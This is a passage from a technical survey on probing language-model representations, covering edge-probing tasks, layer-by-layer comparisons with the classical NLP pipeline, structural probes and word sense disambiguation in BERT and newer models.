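An average over such data can hide real changes. The encoder fine-tuned on Quoref, which did best on coreference of the fine-tuned encoders, improved by 13.3 points on pairs that corefer and lost 1.2 points on the much more numerous pairs that don't. Weighted by the share of each kind of pair, the overall gain is 0.217 × 13.3 − 0.783 × 1.2, or about 1.9 points. Some of the shift could come from the probe answering "yes" more often, but it gained about three correct answers for each one it lost.

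The small differences may also be partly due to the probe, which was linear. It scored 81.2 on coreference, well below the 88.7 that Tenney and colleagues obtained from similar BERT vectors with their two-layer classifier.

In a follow-up, *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) checked 17 datasets for items that a probe could answer from memory. By their count, these made up 98% of the part-of-speech items in OntoNotes, the corpus behind most of the tasks, 71% of its named entities and 32% of its semantic roles, but only 3% of the relations. (The first figure is hard to square with the roughly 92% that a list of most frequent tags achieves on similar data.) They then removed these items and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights:

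| Task, after removal | BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 83.0 | 28.0 |
| Named entities | 84.6 | 38.5 |
| Constituents | 70.6 | 49.0 |
| Semantic roles | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Relations | 65.0 | 26.0 |

These large gaps answer the objection that trained and random encoders often score alike, at least for these tasks. They result partly from the selection, since a random network mostly preserves which words are present, and the researchers removed the items for which that was enough. But removing those items is a reasonable way to measure what training adds beyond word identity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed the same concern by testing how well the probe learns random labels.

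The follow-up also includes a task in which the probe has to decide whether two words are linked. On web text, BERT scored 79.3 and its random copy 72.7. When the link was given and the probe only had to name it, the scores were 80.6 and 42.4. A yes-or-no task leaves less room for scores to differ, and the probe received only the average of the two words' vectors, which hides which word is which. Still, the contrast is a reason not to take good labelling as evidence that a probe could find the links.

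### Later uses

Researchers have continued to adapt the design. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) uses a simpler classifier to test how the choice of linguistic theory affects the results, and *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) uses five of the tasks to evaluate new BERT-style models.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, ran all eight tasks on BERT-base, T5-base and a version of Llama-3-8B adapted to read in both directions. The average scores were 62.9, 58.7 and 58.8, so the far larger Llama model did no better than BERT. This is weak evidence about how much grammar Llama encodes, because the probe used only the first token of each span. These scores are not comparable with those from 2019 because they weight rare and common labels equally.

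Zhou and colleagues mainly tested whether a parse tree improves the vectors. A network that passes information along the tree's links raised BERT's average by 3.7 points, but a plain two-layer network without the tree raised it by 4.5. They conclude that language models don't need the explicit structure. A simpler explanation is that the extra layers make the probe more powerful, in which case the gain reveals little about the vectors.

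Other recent studies use only some of the tasks. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), which probes language models for analogies in literary texts, first checks its probes on easier tasks with one or two spans, including coreference and matching quotations to speakers. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) trains linear probes to classify relations in four instruction-tuned models. The probes' success varied widely between relations, and keywords explained only part of the variation. The probes worked best on the contributions of individual attention heads, the parallel units that move information between words within a layer.

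Later papers extended the structural probe. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) replaced its distance with a nonlinear one that has the same number of parameters, and recovered more links in all six languages tested. In English, the share of links recovered rose from 58.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that multilingual BERT encodes some of the tree in a form that a linear probe misses. The polar probe, from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), also recovers the type and direction of each link. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) studies both the polar probe and the original structural probe.

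Two studies use the original distance but reduce B to 64 dimensions, about the point beyond which Hewitt and Manning found no further gain. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trains it on five models, from BERT to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains it on ordinary dependency trees and then, without further training, measures distances in sentences where a question word is far from the verb it belongs to, as in "What did she say he bought?"

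## Comparing layers: does BERT follow the classical NLP pipeline?

Most edge-probing scores for BERT come from a mixture of all its layers, so they don't show how deep a label becomes decodable. Researchers therefore also compared the layers, and their best-known result is that BERT's layers follow the order in which older language software analysed a sentence.

Such software, for example Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit, ran a chain of separate programs. A tagger assigned parts of speech, a parser built the grammatical tree, and an entity recogniser marked the names of people, places and organisations. Further programs worked out semantic roles and then coreference. Later programs relied on the output of earlier ones, so a tagging mistake could cause errors in all the later steps.

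Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) point out in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* that this design was never universal. Pioneers of machine translation wanted every stage to pass ambiguities on instead of resolving them early. Strict stages became popular only around 1980, partly because psychologists were then proposing that the mind processes sentences in separate modules.

### Early signs in recurrent networks

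ELMo has two LSTM layers above its word vectors. Peters, Neumann and colleagues introduced the model in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) and found that the first layer was better for tagging parts of speech (97.3% against 96.8%) and the second for identifying word senses (an F1 of 69.0 against 67.4). The differences are small but in opposite directions, and Peters and colleagues concluded that the lower layer represents more syntax and the upper one more meaning. Belinkov and colleagues had suggested a similar division for translation encoders.

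*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), by some of the same researchers, extended the comparison to language models built from LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers. According to the summary in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019), in all three kinds of model word structure was clearest in the word vectors, local syntax in the lower layers and longer-range meaning in the upper layers.

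Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, found a similar gradation within syntax. For each word, their probes predicted its part of speech and the labels of the constituents one, two and three levels above it in the tree. Deeper layers were best for decoding constituents higher in the tree, in networks trained on parsing, semantic role labelling, translation or language modelling. The layer from which a label is easiest to decode may therefore reflect how much of the sentence the label depends on, rather than whether it concerns grammar or meaning.

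### Two ways to place a task in a network

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, applied eight edge-probing tasks to both sizes of BERT and calculated two statistics for each task. One comes from the mixture of layers. The probe receives a weighted sum of a word's vectors from layer 0, the word vectors, up to the top layer L:

hᵢ = γ Σ_ℓ s⁽ℓ⁾ hᵢ⁽ℓ⁾, where s = softmax(a)

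The probe learns the numbers a and the scaling factor γ along with its other weights. The average position of the layer weights s is the centre of gravity:

E_s[ℓ] = Σ_ℓ ℓ · s⁽ℓ⁾

The other statistic comes from cumulative scoring. The experimenters train a series of probes, beginning with one that receives only layer 0. Each later probe receives a mixture that includes one more layer. The gain from layer ℓ is the improvement over the previous probe, Δ⁽ℓ⁾ = Score⁽ℓ⁾ − Score⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

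E_Δ[ℓ] = Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ⁽ℓ⁾ / Σ_ℓ Δ⁽ℓ⁾

Here are invented scores for a network with four layers:

| Layers available | Tagging score | Gain | Coreference score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | – | 74 | – |
| 0 to 1 | 94 | 6 | 76 | 2 |
| 0 to 2 | 96 | 2 | 80 | 4 |
| 0 to 3 | 97 | 1 | 86 | 6 |
| 0 to 4 | 97 | 0 | 90 | 4 |

The expected layer for tagging is (1·6 + 2·2 + 3·1 + 4·0)/9, or about 1.4. For coreference it is (1·2 + 2·4 + 3·6 + 4·4)/16, or about 2.8, so coreference comes later.

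Suppose the tagging probe with access to all the layers gives layers 0 to 4 the weights 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. Its centre of gravity is then 2.1, deeper than the expected layer of 1.4. The two can differ because layer 1 may already be enough to tag most words, while the same information is easier to use in layer 2.

Both statistics reduce a whole profile to one number. A task that gained 2 points at each of layers 1 to 4 would have an expected layer of 2.5, and so would a task that gained 4 points at layer 1, 4 at layer 4 and none at layers 2 and 3.

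### The order of tasks in BERT

For BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the results were:

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Dependencies | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Named entities | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Relations | 9.4 | 12.8 |

The expected layers mostly follow the pipeline, although named entities come before dependencies. The centres of gravity separate the tasks less clearly, since those for constituents, dependencies, entities and semantic roles are all within 0.7 of a layer of each other. A probe that weighted layers 0 to 24 equally would have a centre of 12, which is close to the values for proto-roles and relations. Tenney, Das and Pavlick recognise this, and report that BERT concentrates syntactic information in fewer layers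 and spreads semantic information across most of the network.

They also traced the probes' predictions for single sentences through the 12-layer BERT. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", "toronto" is a baseball team. Probes on the lowest layers labelled it a place, and the prediction changed to "organisation" between layers 3 and 7. According to the poster for the paper, the semantic role prediction had already settled on "thing acted on" by layer 2 or 3.

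Another example begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is a broadcaster. The predicted tag for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun over layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed from date to organisation at layers 4 to 5. The agent role became a candidate only over layers 6 to 9.

The changes in the second sentence follow the pipeline's order, but in the first sentence a role was settled before the entity type. A strict pipeline couldn't correct an entity label after assigning the roles. Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggest that the role helped correct the label. The timing fits this explanation, but both predictions might have improved independently as the vectors took in more context.

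### Sentence-level tasks by layer

Jawahar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using ten tasks Conneau and colleagues designed for sentence vectors. They probed the vector that the 12-layer BERT produces for the special token at the start of every text. For each task, the table gives the best layer and the percentage of correct answers at that layer and at the top layer.

| Task | Group | Best layer | Score there | Score at layer 12 |
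|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Word content | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Bigram shift | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Subject number | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Object number | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Odd man out | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
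| Coordination inversion | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues describe BERT as encoding surface information in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The two surface tasks peak early, but four of the five semantic tasks peak in layers 6 to 9, the same layers where the syntactic tasks peak. This overlap is partly due to how the tasks are labelled, since tense and number are arguably grammar. Moving the three tense and number tasks to the syntactic group would make the results fit the proposed order better, but it would leave only two semantic tasks, too few for a general conclusion.

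The best layer can also change when scores are compared with a baseline. For subject number, the raw score peaks at layer 6, but the lead over an untrained BERT is largest at layer 9. For sentence length, the untrained network beats the trained one from layer 6 upwards, by 21 points at the top layer. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes the upper layers store more complex information at the expense of simple properties like this one.

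Another of their experiments shows that depth depends on the difficulty of the examples as well as the task. Probes predicted whether a hidden verb was singular or plural from its vector. With no attractor between subject and verb, accuracy was 90.9% at layer 1 and rose only to 95.7% at layer 8. With one attractor, it rose from 40.4% to 75.7%. With three or four, the best layer was 9, with an accuracy of only about 50%. The grammatical rule is the same in all these sentences, so a task's expected layer must depend on the proportion of easy examples in its test set. This makes it risky to compare tasks from different datasets.

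Their results for phrases don't fit the view that BERT represents syntax mainly in its middle layers. They grouped the vectors of short phrases automatically, without training a probe, and checked how well the groups matched labels such as noun phrase and verb phrase. The match, scored from 0 to 1, was best at layer 1 (0.38) and fell to 0.19 by layer 12.

### Order, location and sequence

The claim that BERT rediscovers the classical NLP pipeline could mean that parts of speech become decodable at a lower layer, on average, than coreference. It could also mean that particular layers are responsible for each task, or that BERT uses parts of speech to work out the parse and then uses the parse to work out semantic roles, as classical pipelines did. Layer scores can support only the first of these claims.

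A high probing score shows that information can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computed it. Each transformer layer adds its result to the vectors it receives, so information from layer 3 can still be present in layer 9. Probing scores also can't show that BERT works in sequence, with each step using the results of earlier ones. The upper layers might resolve coreference from the words and their context without using the part-of-speech tags that a probe finds lower down. To test for a sequence, an experimenter would have to change the part-of-speech information in a low layer and check whether the parse decoded from a higher layer changes too.

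Niu and colleagues question even the average order. They measured how well it fits Jawahar and colleagues' results using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and around 0 when they are unrelated. When they compared each task's best layer with its expected place (surface first, then syntax, then meaning), τ was 0.60, but it fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks. When they assigned every task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the best combined accuracy, τ was 0.46 with the surface tasks and 0.05 without them. These data therefore separate surface tasks from the rest but hardly separate syntax from meaning.

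In BERT-large, the expected layer correlates very strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.93), but the centre of gravity correlates only weakly (r = 0.32, p = 0.44). Tasks later in the pipeline also have gains spread more evenly over the layers, which could also explain their higher expected layers. Perfectly even gains over 24 layers would give an expected layer of 12.5, and all eight tasks fall below that. A task can therefore appear to come late merely because its gains are less concentrated in the lowest layers. In six of the eight tasks, including some of the "late" ones, the largest single gain comes from layer 1, and in all eight it comes from one of the first four layers.

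Gains can also be negative, even though each new probe receives every layer the previous one had. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute this to the probe overfitting when it is given the extra layer. Such drops distort the average. In the invented coreference example, if layer 4 lowered the score by 2 points instead of raising it by 4, the expected layer would fall from 2.8 to 2.0, even though layers 1 to 3 were unchanged.

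These objections don't reverse the order found by cumulative scoring, but they show that this order is also compatible with a network in which all kinds of information develop in parallel and semantic information is spread more evenly across layers. Niu and colleagues consider the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive at best.

### Variation between sentences and words

Niu and colleagues also built a probe, GridLoc, to test whether the same layers matter for every sentence. It learns to weight the words within each layer and then the layers, and these weights can vary from sentence to sentence. They trained it on the ten sentence-level tasks, with 20 random starting points each. For the syntactic and semantic tasks alone, the fit with the pipeline order was again weak (τ = 0.13).

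The layer with the largest weight varied considerably between sentences. In the test for swapped words, its standard deviation was 2.2 layers in one training run and 0.8 in another that differed only in its random start. The weights on words were more consistent and usually made linguistic sense. Probes for tense put the most weight on the verb or its ending, and probes for swapped clauses put the most on the conjunction.

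The exception was tree depth, where the probe gave prepositions the most weight at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at layer 7.3. Both differences concern parts of speech, which the pipeline would assign in a single step. These weights are indirect evidence, because researchers disagree about whether they show what a network relies on, and because GridLoc's own recurrent network can do some of the processing.

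*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) gives more direct evidence that a single task can involve many layers. It probes a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT for parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference in Dutch. The order of tasks was roughly the same as in English. For part-of-speech tagging, both the layer weights and the accuracy peaked between layers 5 and 9.

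They then broke down the average part-of-speech tagging score by word class. The probes on every layer of both models correctly tagged the same 85% of the test words, so any difference between layers had to come from the remaining 1,720 words. Among these, scores for nouns were high from early layers, while scores for verbs kept improving through more layers. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in the later layers. Scores for most closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, improved until about layer 6 and then stayed level.

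The probes' mistakes also changed across layers. Probes on the first half of the layers more often mistook verbs for determiners, while those on the second half more often mistook nouns for adjectives. Two layers with the same overall accuracy can therefore make different words easy to tag. De Vries and colleagues recommend that applications combine several layers instead of using only the best one.

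### The effect of the labelling scheme

A task's position can also depend on how linguists define its labels. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compared three schemes for semantic roles on the same text. PropBank gives the main participants numbered roles that work much the same way for every verb and closely follow syntax. VerbNet groups verbs by their grammatical behaviour and uses about 30 roles, such as agent and recipient. FrameNet groups verbs by the situation they describe, so the roles in a purchase include buyer and seller.

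The researchers probed multilingual BERT with separate layer weights for the verb and its argument. For the argument, the probes for all three schemes (PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet) relied mainly on the layers useful for dependencies. For English verbs, the PropBank probe also relied on these layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower layers useful for identifying the word itself. This makes sense because roles in VerbNet and FrameNet depend on which group the verb belongs to.

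German was an exception. Its PropBank labels produced a profile like those of VerbNet and FrameNet. These labels also had a different origin, since their creators had converted them from FrameNet-style annotations and kept the numbering consistent only within each type of situation. A task can therefore appear at different depths even under two versions of nominally the same scheme.

Part of the effect could come from the number of labels, which in English ranges from 5 for PropBank to 189 for FrameNet. Still, the finding that semantic roles come after parsing was based on PropBank, the scheme closest to syntax. Kuznetsov and Gurevych see their results as refining the pipeline, because older software for semantic roles also identified the verb's meaning before labelling its arguments. Their other tasks broadly confirmed the usual order, with word-level tasks in the lower layers and inference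 between sentences in the higher ones.

### Larger and newer models

Much of the evidence about syntax in transformers still comes from BERT, which accounts for 30% of the results in *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review of 337 papers. Graichen et al. report that earlier reviews found much of the syntactic information in the middle layers.

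The evidence is mixed for models trained to predict the next word, like most large language models. *When Models Know More Than They Say* reports that He, Chen and colleagues (2024) found grammatical features throughout GPT-2's layers, distributed differently depending on the complexity of the sentence. In Llama-3-8B and similar models, Cheng and colleagues found a pattern closer to BERT's, with surface properties fading towards the middle of the network.

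*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison, and it concerns single words. Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in six languages. One set of probes predicted a word's lexeme, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked". Another predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

Inflection remained decodable throughout, and in English linear probes were 90% to 100% accurate at nearly every layer. Accuracy on lexemes started at 80% to 100% and fell with depth, most of all in Turkish, where it dropped from 95% to 25%. The decline for lexemes agrees with BERT's results on word content, but inflection doesn't belong to any particular stage of the pipeline.

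Li and Subramani also measured selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random labels assigned to each word form. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes, which they take as a sign that the lexeme probes relied on surface cues. But low selectivity is unsurprising for lexemes, because a probe can match a word form to either its lexeme or a random label largely by recognising the form. They add that the lexeme task has far more possible answers and many rare words, which may explain part of the decline.

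They also added the average difference between two inflected forms, such as past tense and "-ing", to a word's vector, and the probe's prediction usually switched. They didn't measure the model's own output, so the experiment shows how the vectors are arranged but not whether the model uses this arrangement.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) directly compared sentence vectors from DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Some pairs of sentences had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Others were paraphrases. The similarity score is 0 for unrelated sets of vectors and 1 when the nearest neighbours match exactly.

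For sentence pairs with the same syntax, similarity stayed above 0.7 at every layer when the vectors preserved word order. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, rose in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Syntactic similarity therefore appears before semantic similarity, which is consistent with the pipeline, but it stays high after semantic similarity rises. BERT may also need little analysis to produce the early syntactic similarity, since the individual words largely determine the sequence of parts of speech.

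To test whether the two kinds of information are separable, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same syntax into a vector S. They then removed its direction from each sentence vector X:

X′ = X − (X · S / ‖S‖²) S

They did the same for meaning, using the average vector of a sentence's translations into six languages. Removing meaning left syntactic similarity almost intact, while removing syntax reduced the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers. One would expect this if the representation of meaning builds on syntax.

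A simpler test gave a different result. At the best layer, the correct paraphrase was originally among a sentence's three closest matches 85% of the time. Removing syntax raised this to 90%, perhaps because sentences that shared only their grammar no longer looked alike. The researchers edited vectors they had already extracted and didn't run the rest of the model on the edited versions, so neither result shows whether DeepSeek-V3 uses syntax to compute meaning.

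## Word sense and lexical meaning in contextual embeddings

Researchers compared BERT's layers mainly on tasks about how words combine, which show little about what a single word means. "Bank", for example, can mean the side of a river or a financial institution, and BERT's vectors for its uses might form a separate group for each meaning. These groups might match dictionary senses or finer differences in context.

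The standard test is word sense disambiguation, in which a system chooses the right sense of a word from a fixed list. For English, the list usually comes from WordNet, a lexical database with very fine distinctions, such as separate senses for a bank as an institution and a bank as a building. Many of the labelled examples come from SemCor, a corpus that human annotators marked with WordNet senses. The usual baseline always chooses a word's most frequent sense, and it is hard to beat because most words have one dominant sense.

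### Nearest-neighbour sense labelling

In the simplest method, which needs no trained probe, the experimenter runs labelled sentences through a frozen model and averages the target word's vectors for each sense. A new use of the word then gets the sense whose average is nearest to its own vector.

Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, and that six labelled uses of "bank" gave these results:

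| Sense | Vectors of the labelled uses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| River | (2, 5), (2, 8), (5, 8) | (3, 7) |
| Institution | (5, 5), (8, 1), (8, 3) | (7, 3) |

A new use has the vector (4, 5). Its distance from the river average is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, and its distance from the institution average is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. The method therefore chooses "river".

Another version skips the averaging and copies the label of the nearest single example. The nearest example here is (5, 5), at a distance of 1, so the answer changes to "institution". Averages are less sensitive to one unusual example, but they work badly if a sense forms several separate groups. Using single examples lets researchers read the sentence behind each decision. Researchers often compare vectors by cosine similarity instead of distance, which gives the same two answers here.

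Neither version has trainable weights, so overly powerful probes are not a concern, but a trained classifier might separate senses that these methods do not.

### BERT's scores

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, used averages from SemCor to label words in a standard set of test texts. BERT-base reached an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for the most-frequent-sense baseline and 70.1 for ELMo. (F1 equals accuracy when a system answers every item.) BERT's score rose from layer to layer, much as ELMo's upper layer had done better on word senses than its lower one. BERT's vectors thus carry information about senses, but the method closes less than a fifth of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

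Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, used the single nearest example instead. They compared BERT-large with ELMo and Flair, which combines a static embedding with the states of two character-level language models. The table gives F1 scores and the average number of labelled examples per word sense.

| Test | Examples per sense | Most frequent sense | Flair | ELMo | BERT |
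|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 | 11.2 | 54.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 76.1 |
| Senseval-3 | 32.6 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| SemEval 2007, coarse senses | 5.4 | 70.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| SemEval 2007, fine senses | 6.8 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 52.6 | 59.8 |

BERT beats the baseline by about 20 points on the two Senseval tests, which come with their own training sentences, and by 10 or 11 on the SemEval tests, where the training examples come from other kinds of text. It also beats the best earlier systems on Senseval. On SemEval it scores far below a network by Vial and colleagues (2019), which was trained on BERT's vectors and scored 90.6 and 71.4. That network had other advantages, but its scores suggest that the vectors contain more information about word senses than nearest-neighbour matching recovers.

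Wiedemann and colleagues also plotted each model's vectors for "bank" in six senses. Flair's were scattered and ELMo's only slightly separated, while BERT's formed clear groups for some of the senses. BERT therefore largely separates the river sense from the institution sense. Its mistakes often involve closer senses. In one case, BERT matched a sentence about paying a cheque into "the bank" (the institution) with one about money deposited in "his bank", which the annotators had labelled as a building.

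### Topic, grammar and misleading context

The nearest example can also be similar for reasons unrelated to the word's sense. BERT matched a sentence about a marine throwing a grenade from a "grass bank" to one about guns lining a "river bank", although the training data contained other sentences about grass banks. The military topic apparently outweighed the type of bank. BERT also matched the verb "balloon" to the noun. When Wiedemann and colleagues allowed only examples with the same part of speech, the best scores on the SemEval tests rose from 81.2 to 85.3 and from 60.9 to 63.2.

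Coenen and colleagues directly tested how context affects a word's vector, using 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that contain the same word in different senses. One pair is "He thereupon went to London" and "He went prone on his stomach". For each sentence, they compared the shared word's vector with the average vector for its sense in that sentence and the average for its sense in the other. They then joined the two sentences with "and" and repeated the comparison.

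At the last layer, the vector was closer to the wrong average in 2.43% of the separate sentences and 8.23% of the joined ones. Adding a random sentence had no such effect. The other sentence moves the vector towards the wrong sense, though seldom far enough to change the label. This shift could come from the misleading context or from the second "went" itself, since the random sentences presumably didn't repeat the word. Both error rates are far below the roughly 29% in the ordinary test, probably because there are only two senses to choose from and each average apparently includes the sentence being tested.

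BERT's vectors also reflect differences in meaning that dictionaries don't list. Coenen and colleagues plotted 1,000 uses of "die" from Wikipedia and found separate groups for three meanings. Within one group, the position of each use depended partly on how many people had died. Reducing 768 dimensions to two can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the plot is only suggestive evidence.

To isolate information about senses, they trained a matrix to bring uses of the same sense closer together. Projecting the vectors onto 128 dimensions with this matrix preserved the score of the full vectors (71.2), while a random projection of the same size lowered it to 69.6. The matrix also seemed to pick out different directions from Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, so BERT may keep much of its information about senses apart from its information about grammar. This conclusion is tentative because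 the trained projection scored only slightly higher than the random one.

### Rare senses

Nearest-neighbour labelling can't assign a sense that has no labelled examples, and many WordNet senses have none or only one or two. An embedding averaged over two sentences reflects their topics as much as the word's meaning. Voting among many neighbours makes rare senses even harder to assign, because frequent senses have more labelled examples. Wiedemann and colleagues therefore limited the number of neighbours to the number of examples of the word's rarest sense.

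Newer systems compensate for the shortage by using dictionary definitions, which exist for every sense. BEM, from 2020, uses one encoder for the word in its sentence and another for the definitions, then chooses the definition whose vector best matches the word's.

The labels are part of the problem. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman et al., 2026) used GPT-5.5 to relabel all 226,036 annotated words in SemCor. The new label differed from the original for 21.3% of all words and 29.9% of verbs. Not every difference is an error in SemCor, but retraining BEM on the new labels raised its accuracy from 77.7% to 81.1% on a test set that humans had labelled years earlier.

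For BEM and two similar systems, accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points on words used in a sense other than the first one listed in WordNet, which is usually the most common, and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on words used in their first sense. Training on the original labels had apparently made these systems choose the most common sense too often. Coenen and colleagues took their averages from the same corpus, so the labels may also explain some of BERT's apparent mistakes in 2019.

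### Degrees of ambiguity

Some words are easier to divide into senses than others. "Rock" can mean a stone or a kind of music, which are clearly different, but "book" can mean an object or its contents, and many sentences involve both. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2021) tested whether BERT's vectors reflect how easily a word divides into senses.

"Let's Play Mono-Poly: BERT Can Reveal Words' Polysemy Level and Partitionability into Senses" (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2021) took ten SemCor sentences for each of 418 words with one sense and 418 words with several. For each word, it averaged the cosine similarities between the embeddings of all pairs of uses, a measure Ethayarajh had introduced as "self-similarity". Words with one sense had the highest similarity at every layer. Ambiguous words had lower similarity when their ten sentences were drawn at random from the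 corpus, and the lowest when the sentences covered as many senses as possible.

Even when all ten sentences used an ambiguous word in the same sense, its vectors were less alike than those of an unambiguous word. Garí Soler and Apidianaki conclude that BERT learned during training which words are ambiguous. They suggest it did so because ambiguous words occur in more varied contexts.

Frequency is a rival explanation, since common words tend to have more senses. A classifier using only word frequency distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous words with 77% accuracy, compared with 79% for one using BERT's similarities. This is a difference of two or three words in a test set of 126. Better evidence comes from groups of words matched for frequency. The similarities still decreased as the number of senses grew, and the differences were significant in most of English BERT's layers.

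They also used a dataset in which people rated how similar two uses of a word were, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (the same). For each of 56 words, they clustered BERT's vectors and measured how well separated the clusters were. This separation correlated with how closely the human raters agreed about the word (ρ = 0.69). Clustering the uses by the human ratings instead gave a correlation of 0.80. BERT's figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of 12 layers, chosen on the same 56 words. Still, it suggests that BERT's vectors are hard to divide into senses for many of the same words that people find hard.

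Professional lexicographers also disagree about fine distinctions. Philippov and colleagues asked three of them to label 363 test items independently. All three chose the same WordNet sense for only 35.5% of the items, and merging similar senses raised this to 63.1%. For example, two chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and one the legal sense in a sentence about whether there was evidence that a jury had acted out of passion. The items were selected because GPT-5.5 disagreed with their existing labels, which made them difficult, so agreement on ordinary text would be higher. But for items like these, a mismatch between a model's vectors and WordNet may reflect a distinction that people don't draw consistently either.

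### One vector for each word

Some applications need a word's general meaning rather than its meaning in one sentence. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) tested how best to extract a single vector per word from BERT, using six languages and five tasks. It compared feeding BERT the word alone with averaging the word's vectors over 10 or 100 sentences, and varied which layers the vectors came from.

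The table gives some results for single layers, with vectors averaged over up to 100 sentences. Similarity is the correlation with human ratings of English word pairs. Analogies are questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", scored by the share of correct answers. Translation measures how highly the correct German word ranks among the candidates for an English one, where 1 is a perfect score.

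| Layer | Similarity | Analogies | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.503 | 0.220 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.510 | 0.285 | 0.400 |
| 6 | 0.459 | 0.240 | 0.373 |
| 9 | 0.361 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| 12 | 0.390 | 0.229 | 0.287 |

In their layer-by-layer comparison, the best layer was between 1 and 5 for every task and language. This is compatible with Coenen and colleagues' finding that higher layers are better for telling senses apart, because information that distinguishes two uses of "bank" is unwanted when the aim is a single vector for both.

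Averaging several lower layers worked better than any single layer. For words entered alone, the mean similarity score was 0.561 with layers 0 to 6 and 0.218 with the top six. Entering words in sentences also helped, but 100 sentences were hardly better than 10. The resulting vectors beat fastText's static embeddings on analogies, on relations such as synonymy, and on similarity in three of four languages, but fastText did better overall on translation and on searching for documents in another language. The comparison isn't exact because the two kinds of vector came from different training text.

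Averaging a word's contextual embeddings over sentences remains common. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses this method to extract word vectors from large language models. The average mixes a word's senses, as a static embedding does, so the vector for "bank" will mostly reflect whichever sense is more common in the sample.

### Word sense in large language models

The scores from 2019 are far out of date. Philippov and colleagues gave language models a word in its context with a numbered list of its WordNet senses. GPT-5.5 chose the right sense 95.6% of the time, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%. Always choosing the most frequent sense was right 61.6% of the time. Shuffling the list hardly changed the results. Merging similar senses raised all three models' scores to almost 99%.

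The 95.6% depends partly on corrections by the lexicographers, who could change a label only where GPT-5.5 had disagreed with it. On the earlier labels, GPT-5.5 scored 91.8%, well above the 83.2% that Meconi and colleagues (2025) reported for GPT-4o on nearly the same test, and close to the 91.25% that a human expert scored on a sample of it. *Inspicio* (2026) reports that in the earlier studies, accuracy increased with model size, but even the strongest systems made mistakes on rare or subtle senses.

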